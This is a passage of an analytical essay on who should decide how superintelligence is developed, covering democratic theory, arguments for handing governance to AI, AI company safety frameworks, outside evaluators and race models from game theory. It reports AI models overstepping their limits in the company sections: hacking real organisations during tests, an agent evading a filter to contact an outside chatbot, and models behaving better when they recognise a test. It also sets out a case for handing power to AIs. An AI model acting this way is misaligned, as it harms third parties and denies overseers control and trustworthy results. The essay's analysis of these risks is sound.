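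The principle is hard to apply, because who is affected can depend on the result. Suppose Americans vote on whether to share an AI medicine with Kenya. If the proposal passes, it affects Kenyans, who should therefore have had a vote. If it fails, their lives don't change, so arguably they had no claim to one. Nobody would know who was entitled to vote until the votes were counted. Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible decision, which would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything.

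A worldwide vote on superintelligence is much less strange than one on a town's swimming pool, which sounds absurd. Launching a superintelligence could kill or enrich people everywhere, so any plausible version of the principle would include them all. Goodin recognizes that a world electorate is a long way off. He also discusses weaker protections, such as limiting what states may do to outsiders and making them pay compensation, though compensation would be useless after human extinction.

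Nozick gives the best reason to doubt that being affected is enough for a vote. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice may change all their lives, but they have no right to vote on it. A supporter of giving everyone affected a vote can reply that the men have no claim to marry her, while everyone has a claim not to die because of somebody else's project. This is a good reply, but it narrows the principle. A shareholder whose stock would fall if governments banned superintelligence would be affected by the ban without having the same claim to a vote.

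Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. This resolves the swimming pool example, because a stranger on another continent would have almost no say. In the earlier example of a launch with a 5% risk, the patient gained 36 years on average and the healthy person without access to the new medicine lost 2.5, so the patient would get 14.4 times as many votes as the healthy person.

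If votes are weighted by stake and everyone votes for whatever benefits them most, the side with the larger total stake wins. The vote then gives the same answer as adding up gains and losses, so the objection that expected-value calculations ignore individual rights also applies to weighted votes.

The weights also depend on the risk, which is in dispute. The person without access has 50 years left, so she stands to lose 10 years if the risk is 20% and about three weeks if it is 0.12%. Her vote would weigh more than 160 times as much under the first estimate as under the second. Officials would have to decide how dangerous AI is before the vote on what to do about it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that rough weights are better than ignoring stakes, and for many decisions they would be right. But equal votes are easier to defend for AI, because experts disagree this much about the risk.

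Future people make the problem worse because they cannot vote, and the decision helps determine whether they ever exist. If a launch kills everyone, they never will, so a principle that counts only people actually affected would not protect them when they have the most to lose. But if trustees cast one vote for each person who might ever live, they would always outvote the living. Wales has taken a more modest approach since 2016, with a commissioner who represents future generations by advising public bodies but cannot overrule them.

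A legislature can more easily justify restraining its own companies than letting them take risks with the whole world. A ban may deprive foreigners of cures, but they seldom have a right to demand that another country's companies develop a product for them. They have a much stronger complaint if that country lets its companies endanger their lives. A path that endangers people abroad therefore needs some form of agreement between countries as well as approval at home.

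### Handing the decisions to AI

Handoverism is the view that AI systems should take over governing decisions. It became a public dispute with a report by the news site Axios, which CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* dates to 25 November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report, in which unnamed sources said some Anthropic employees had come to believe that people will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this account.

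People can hand control to AIs without formally transferring power. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes AIs making the important decisions while people go along with them, and compares this to a child king who trusts his grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king might still be able to overrule the vizier, but studying the vizier would be a better way to predict what the kingdom will do than studying the king.

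*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes an unusually full case for deliberately handing power to AIs. AIs could become more virtuous than people, because developers can train them to be good, whereas evolution shaped people without moral aims. They could also understand more and decide faster, which might be essential during an intelligence explosion. Almost every past society committed terrible wrongs that it barely noticed, and ours is probably no exception. An AI that thought carefully about ethics might notice the wrongs we miss. Bentham's Bulldog would wait to hand over power until AIs are demonstrably aligned, have stable preferences, reason well about ethics, remain willing to change their minds, and have proved themselves in smaller tasks such as running a company.

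Bentham's Bulldog gives three answers to the objection that letting AIs decide would disenfranchise people. Voters already hand power to representatives. People could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. And if digital minds can be conscious, they may one day vastly outnumber people, in which case keeping power with humans would disenfranchise almost everyone.

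The comparison with representatives is weak, because voters can remove representatives. The argument about digital minds is stronger, since a small human minority that ruled over billions of conscious beings would need a strong justification. But if each copy of a digital mind had a vote, a company could create voters by copying minds, and whoever owned the most chips would win elections.

NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes a post in which Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favours a handover to AI. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for thousands of years as faster and better than democracy. He doubts that it is, but thinks nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency even if it were. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Estlund's objection to rule by experts supports him, because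 knowing better than everyone would not give an AI the right to rule. So does Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could change his mind at any time.

A supporter of handover can reply that voting matters only because it tends to produce good decisions, and that the welfare of whole galaxies outweighs voting. This will persuade people who already judge governments purely by results, but even they need some way to tell whether the results are good. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking the AI whether it has found moral truths, once people have some assurance that it is good at philosophy. But then people would be relying on the AI's judgment to establish that they should rely on it.

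Amodei objects to AI that governs, but not to AI that does whole jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug. *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), a conference address, draws a similar line. It borrows from software design the principle of separating the choice of policy from the tools that carry it out, and argues that AI may help with the tools but only people may decide the policy.

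Competition may make that line hard to hold. In his lecture *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his personal view, Ball imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and invests money better without people involved. Its managers would have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happened across the economy, people could lose control without anyone deciding that they should. A reader of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that people who only review an AI's proposals will lose the skill to take over again, because judging difficult work depends on having done it. Lazar and Pascal expect governments to hand over control too, first letting AGI carry out policies and then letting it set priorities.

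Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, says no AI company has a real alternative. He thinks their leaders know a handover would be unpopular, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help them work out the details. The only alternative he considers better is not building superintelligence. He thinks the others he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last.

OpenAI's moving limit outlines an alternative but isn't yet a full plan, and Amodei's answer is also incomplete. Obsolete quotes him telling CBS in September that he would consider "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which would take years to arrange. He suggests who should control a superintelligence but doesn't explain how they could. If competition would force people to hand over power once superintelligence exists, Amodei's argument for self-determination is also a reason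 not to build it.

Ball wants people to keep control and, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, defends this by pointing out that humans built civilisation. The article criticises his safeguards because they might limit information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. Most people would then have little say over AI, even though humans were in charge.

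### Could a limited handover be legitimate?

*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a more modest proposal, which would give a superintelligence legal authority over a single task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People could suspend or replace the system, and its authority would expire unless they renewed it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, then applies six conditions drawn mainly from political theory and AI safety research.

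| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can understand and assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and penalise the system | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails, and needs new political theory |
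| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Society still functions if the system breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Central banks show how people can control an institution that knows more than they do. Legislators may not be able to set interest rates well, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint someone else. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. Rost argues that the checks on a superintelligence would all fail together if people could not judge its performance for themselves, because every check depends on that ability.

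One could object that a test built from democratic theory was bound to reject rule by a machine. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. That shows the test can distinguish between institutions, but the machine's failure on legitimacy still follows almost directly from the assumption that no human could understand its reasoning. Rost accepts that better interpretability tools might solve the problem if the reasoning were merely hidden.

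The assumption also fits some tasks better than others. A mathematician can check a proof she could not have found herself, and weapons inspectors can check photographs and power records that an AI has singled out. No such check exists for a claim that a country should accept more risk for the sake of longer lives. Rost suggests restricting an AI's authority to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and having several AIs check one another. Under those limits, an AI might legitimately report that a country has hidden a data centre, but people would decide what to do about it.

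## How AI companies make these decisions

Executives at a few companies make most decisions about the direction of AI. They follow safety frameworks, which their own companies wrote and can change. In a framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do if a model has them.

### From a capability test to a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could create entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it will have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it says it will also have them during development.

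Suppose OpenAI trains a model that may be very good at hacking. Its staff test what the model can do, compare the results with the thresholds, and check whether the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and may reject the group's advice. The board can reverse the decision.

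A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which can make the results misleading. The tests can also do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that outside testers work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced, and that cyber tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three real organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic paused its partners' cyber tests and later resumed them.

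Even good tests leave room for judgment. Anthropic's position on its own research-speed threshold, for example, was uncertain. McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees that policy, knows the work extremely well but has an obvious interest in Anthropic's success.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for frontier developers, called for a developer to pause if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause related work as well. They would all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone, without other developers pausing related work.

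### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They may therefore give up profit for safety, but the public cannot use this law to make them do so, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance.

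Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses some of the directors. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the Trust would choose a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority, but a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

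A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds OpenAI's models. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the framework would allow it. Formally, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's Trust. However, the Foundation's board and the company's board began with nearly the same members, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling themselves. The Foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, and its charitable funds grow with the share price.

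OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The board had given little public explanation, and one that explained a specific danger might do better. But directors who overrule a chief executive also need enough of the staff to accept the decision.

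In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI alone. He also expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. Neither statement gives anyone outside OpenAI the power to stop the company.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its promise to pause development. It dropped the promise because competitors had not matched it. Anthropic still says it would delay development to contain a catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead.

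thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He credits it with regular risk reports, every three to six months, and with requiring senior executives, the board and the Trust to approve big advances in capability. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. If the second list is what safety requires, a company that follows only the first is by its own account doing too little.

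Anthropic lost trust by making the change, because people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. People outside the company could read the new policy but not block it. Anthropic can fairly say that an honest plan is better than a promise it would break under pressure. But the old promise was meant for times when keeping it would be hard, and Anthropic withdrew it before such a time came.

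### OpenAI pauses and shelves a model

In September 2026 OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most advanced models to work on safety. News agencies reported different triggers. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had evaded a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites.

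Altman and Brockman say the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, Infobae reports, but they do not quantify the harm. They complain that they have to make momentous safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. Outsiders could likewise complain that they cannot easily judge OpenAI's standards, because the company was the main source of information about its own pause.

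At the end of September OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. By late November it had released a successor, Astra 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*). OpenAI therefore lost perhaps two months of sales from a better model.

The safety process may have worked, with researchers finding a fault and the company fixing it before the next release. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November a risk it had rejected in September. Outsiders would need to run the same tests on both models to tell which happened, but customers never received GPT-6.1.

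### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic delayed its next AI model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

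Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The staff transfers also take some senior technical leaders away from improving the models. But Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues. If researchers use the six weeks to find better training methods, the next model will arrive later but may be more capable, and AI progress will slow by less than six weeks.

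Anthropic's trial 14-day hold on capability research begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Staff may still use the model for safety and security research if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. Safety research is hard to separate from capability research, as the history of human feedback shows.

The hold would not have disrupted research much in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Three holds would have kept the newest model out of capability research for a total of 42 days, during which researchers could have used the previous one. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal records could check whether it obeyed the hold, but its customers could not.

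### Evaluators inside the company

If no outsiders work inside a company, the public may learn of a problem very late. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its AI model Gemini had hacked three companies in May. An embedded evaluator with employee-like access might have reported this sooner.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement of this kind on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details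 when a risk question requires them. To prevent leaks, even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

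Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish and is there because Anthropic invited it.

Publication can still matter. METR's best-known findings about Anthropic come from separate reviews, some of them older than the embedded team. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found in November that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the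 level of acceleration that was occurring". Investors and legislators would have struggled to find either fault themselves.

The November study also shows how a company can limit such a check. According to thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. The embedded team has a better agreement. But Anthropic still regards details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and outsiders may need those details most to judge how fast it is advancing.

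### How independent are the evaluators?

In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic seems to have softened its position within days, but both companies still choose who reviews them.

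The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who moves between laboratories could carry secrets to a competitor. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but it would discourage staff from speaking frankly.

РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face break-in, although the researchers said its main conclusions stayed the same. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluations, broad access, and protection of evaluators from retaliation.

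METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, because it needs the companies' cooperation, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is more worrying, because Altman and Brockman say they need to know how their rivals' standards compare with their own, and governments need to know this too.

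Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate. Krell still prefers six to none, and suggests that Anthropic add more as its models become more capable.

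### What employees can do

Employees see problems before outsiders do, and they are hard to replace. The halt to GPT-6.1 suggests that researchers can sometimes stop a release by objecting internally. But the 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows that staff can also stop a board from removing the chief executive. Many of them owned shares in the company that would have lost value in a crisis.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to press coverage listed by The AI Daily Brief.

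The endorsement made the letter more influential in Washington but also suggests that the signatories asked little of the companies. They requested tools for slowing down and did not threaten to stop work if their employers refused to use them. They could reasonably answer that one company's staff cannot slow the whole industry, which is why they wrote to the government. Refusing to work on a particular model would put more pressure on executives, but it would also risk the employees' jobs.

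Evaluators could give worried employees a safer way to raise concerns. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately. An employee could then describe a problem without first persuading a manager or contacting a journalist.

### Does a careful leader pull others along?

Anthropic's founders justified building frontier AI with a theory that Amodei calls the race to the top. A careful company publishes its safety techniques, and others adopt them. Its good practices also attract researchers, so competitors copy them to compete for staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

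The spread of safety frameworks gives the theory some support. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. OpenAI's quick agreement to admit embedded evaluators is better evidence, although both companies then tried to limit what evaluators could publish.

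Companies can also copy one another's lower standards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which fits the same pattern. Competitors seem more willing to copy practices that are easy to adopt or attract staff than practices that would make them lose their lead.

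Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field, but it also has the most influence on others, and he sees a real tension between the two. His theory does not require Anthropic to lead, though he thinks it works less well if the company is behind. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Critics suspect that Anthropic calls for strict rules to protect its lead, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his proposals would revive that accusation.

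Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts later hazards by about 64%. As a rough guide, if competition from Anthropic brings dangerous systems forward by a year, the company's influence and its own safety research must together cut the danger by at least that much to make up for the lost time. If competition brings them forward by only a month, a cut of about 8% is enough.

Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. Anthropic's defenders can say that another company would have taken its customers and researchers and been less careful with them. That is plausible for the years when Anthropic was following others, but less convincing now that it is speeding up, probably with the help of models it has not released.

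### After the stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later it announced the delay of its next model, so the listing did not prevent it from making a modest sacrifice. The money may have made the delay easier, because a company with large reserves depends less on its next round of funding.

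A long pause would be harder for a listed company because investors could sell their shares, which would reduce the wealth of employees who own some and make it more expensive to raise money for chips. But a listed company can also face heavy penalties for misleading investors, so it has more to lose if it makes false claims about its safety measures.

If Anthropic decided that nobody could build AI safely and stopped developing it, investors would have the strongest reason to object, because much of the company's value depends on future models. The trustees own no shares, so they are better placed than the executives to insist on stopping. But unless Anthropic has changed the rules it described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could then take away the Trust's powers.

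## How competition limits what each decider can choose

Even if Anthropic's trustees kept their powers and decided to stop development, OpenAI and Google could carry on. A developer or government that prefers caution may race anyway, because it expects its rivals to race and would rather win than lose. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this reasoning is sound.

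### Two kinds of race

Suppose two states, A and B, could each build a superintelligence. Each scores a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 80, a future its rival leads at 60, and extinction at 0. Each also thinks it would build more safely than its rival, so it expects a 10% chance of extinction if it wins the race, 20% if its rival wins, and 5% if both hold back. Racing alone then has an expected score of 0.9 × 100 = 90, and letting the rival race alone has an expected score of 0.8 × 60 = 48. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected score is the average of the two, 69. A's score comes first in each pair.

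| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 76, 76 | 48, 90 |
| A races | 90, 48 | 69, 69 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (90 rather than 76) or races (69 rather than 48), and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 69 each, although both would prefer the 76 they would get if neither raced. Promises don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its own, but enforcement does. With a penalty of more than 14 points for racing, neither state would want to break an agreement that the other was keeping. With a penalty of more than 21 points, each would hold back even if its rival raced.

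The next table keeps the same scores but uses higher odds of extinction, taken from *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He supposes that the chance of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither side rushes.

| | B holds back | B races |
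|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 72, 72 | 24, 50 |
| A races | 50, 24 | 37, 37 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. A does best by matching B, since holding back gives A 72 rather than 50 if B holds back, and racing gives A 37 rather than 24 if B races. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable because neither state gains by changing course alone. The states can sustain joint restraint without penalties, but each needs some trust in the other. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will is above about 37%. Evidence that B fears extinction, or has already slowed down, could be enough to persuade A.

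Defenders of racing usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, quoted in the post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, says that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button". Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence is dangerous enough to make the race instead a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game or stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety risks, models races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

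Carlsmith claims only that nobody should assume a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that some players may fit neither table. A government that thinks AI poses no risk of extinction will race whatever its rivals do, and may not even want a joint slowdown. Its rivals would have to convince it of the danger before trust could help.

### A race that rewards carelessness

In the two tables, each side either races or holds back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can also choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

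A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

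s = μ/(e × n),

or teams take every precaution if that comes to more than 1. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also model teams that know their own capability, or every team's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
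|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger here, and so, surprisingly, does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but one with a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay in front. Teams without this information cannot react to a close race because they cannot tell that it is close.

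Adding teams can sometimes make the world slightly safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. If capability also matters much more than risk-taking, a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues do not allow for a disaster much worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes this limit. Suppose two equally capable states score a safe victory at 1, a defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −C, and the technology is fairly predictable. With the paper's 15% risk from racing, its formulas give three results:

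- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- If C is above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races.

A government that thinks extinction is ten times as bad as losing to its rival should therefore stop on its own. That doesn't seem an extreme view, since extinction would kill all its citizens. But the result depends on accepting the 15% and on the states being evenly matched. If one is well ahead, it may want to pause, but the other may see that pause as its only chance to catch up.

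The two thresholds also depend on how much better winning is than losing. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have questioned whether winning would bring a decisive advantage. If losing were worth 30% as much to a state as winning, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Another weakness of the 2013 model is that teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the simplest version, this risk is constant, at rate λ. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

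| Danger | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; lasting restraint is impossible |
| λ between the two limits | Race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Can keep pace with safety research; constant racing by both is no longer stable |

If α is 2, β is 1 and the speed of safety research (g) is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so firms race when the danger (λ) is 0.3. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At the same λ, restraint then becomes possible and constant racing becomes unstable, because firms that keep pace with faster safety research give up less by not racing. Public money for safety research could therefore slow the race as well as make AI safer. However, nobody has measured λ, α or β for real companies, so the model cannot be used to predict what OpenAI and Anthropic will do.

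Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information, which is that restraint breaks down if firms can hide their internal models for too long. In the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects its rival to notice cheating and start racing. A firm that hides its models for long enough can cheat and build a large lead before anyone responds. This is a real concern, since Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

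The two results are compatible. A leader is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close behind, but has less reason to do so when it knows the rival has kept its word. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company is respecting a limit on the speed of development without revealing how capable its models are, though this would be hard if the limit were on capability.

### The unilateralist's curse

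A dangerous project can go ahead even if nobody cares about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want the best for everyone, any of whom can act alone. If each has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project safe, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

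1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the highest bidder at an auction decides the price. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders to pay too much.

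Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each can demand stronger evidence before going ahead, because anyone who wants to go ahead is likely to be the group's most optimistic member. Or they can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, for example by following existing laws or holding a vote.

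In the example, a majority vote would lower the risk to 0.9%, because at least three of the five developers would have to be wrong at once. But like Condorcet's theorem, this assumes independent mistakes. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, a vote leaves the risk at 10%. A vote among AI developers would also leave out everyone who decided that frontier AI was too dangerous to build, so the voters would be unusually optimistic.

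The curse works in reverse when everyone must agree. If any of five countries can veto a beneficial project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. The veto powers of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council create this problem, as would a rule that let any one government stop a safe and useful AI. One mistaken refusal can also block a pause that works only if every leading laboratory joins.

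Critics say that history favours people who act alone. The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors admit this may be so. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would probably have objected. They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been too conformist. That is fair, but a better answer is that nobody could correct a launch that killed everyone, whereas people could correct a bad scientific theory or an unwise leak.

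### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

A cautious developer can accept all of this and still argue that it should take part, because a less careful one would otherwise build the same thing. Whether that is right depends partly on how likely the replacement is. With Carlsmith's odds, the risk of extinction is 50% if the careful developer builds superintelligence. If it abstains, and the chance that someone worse builds it anyway is q, the risk is

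0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.5q.

Taking part reduces the risk only if q is above 80%. If joining the race gives the careful developer just an even chance of finishing first, the risk from taking part rises to 55%, and q has to be above 90%.

The threshold for taking part is much lower for a developer that also wants to be in charge. Under the scores in the assurance table, such a developer should take part if it is sure to win and q is above 46%. A developer that cites only safety as its reason may therefore be relying on its wish to win, and it should have to say how much of its argument holds without that wish.

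The developer also needs evidence about how far ahead it is. Abstaining delays superintelligence by little more than a month if its rivals are a month behind, but gives safety researchers three years if the rivals are three years behind. A large lead also weakens the case for hurrying, because the argument can at most justify going fast enough to stay in front, and a developer that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

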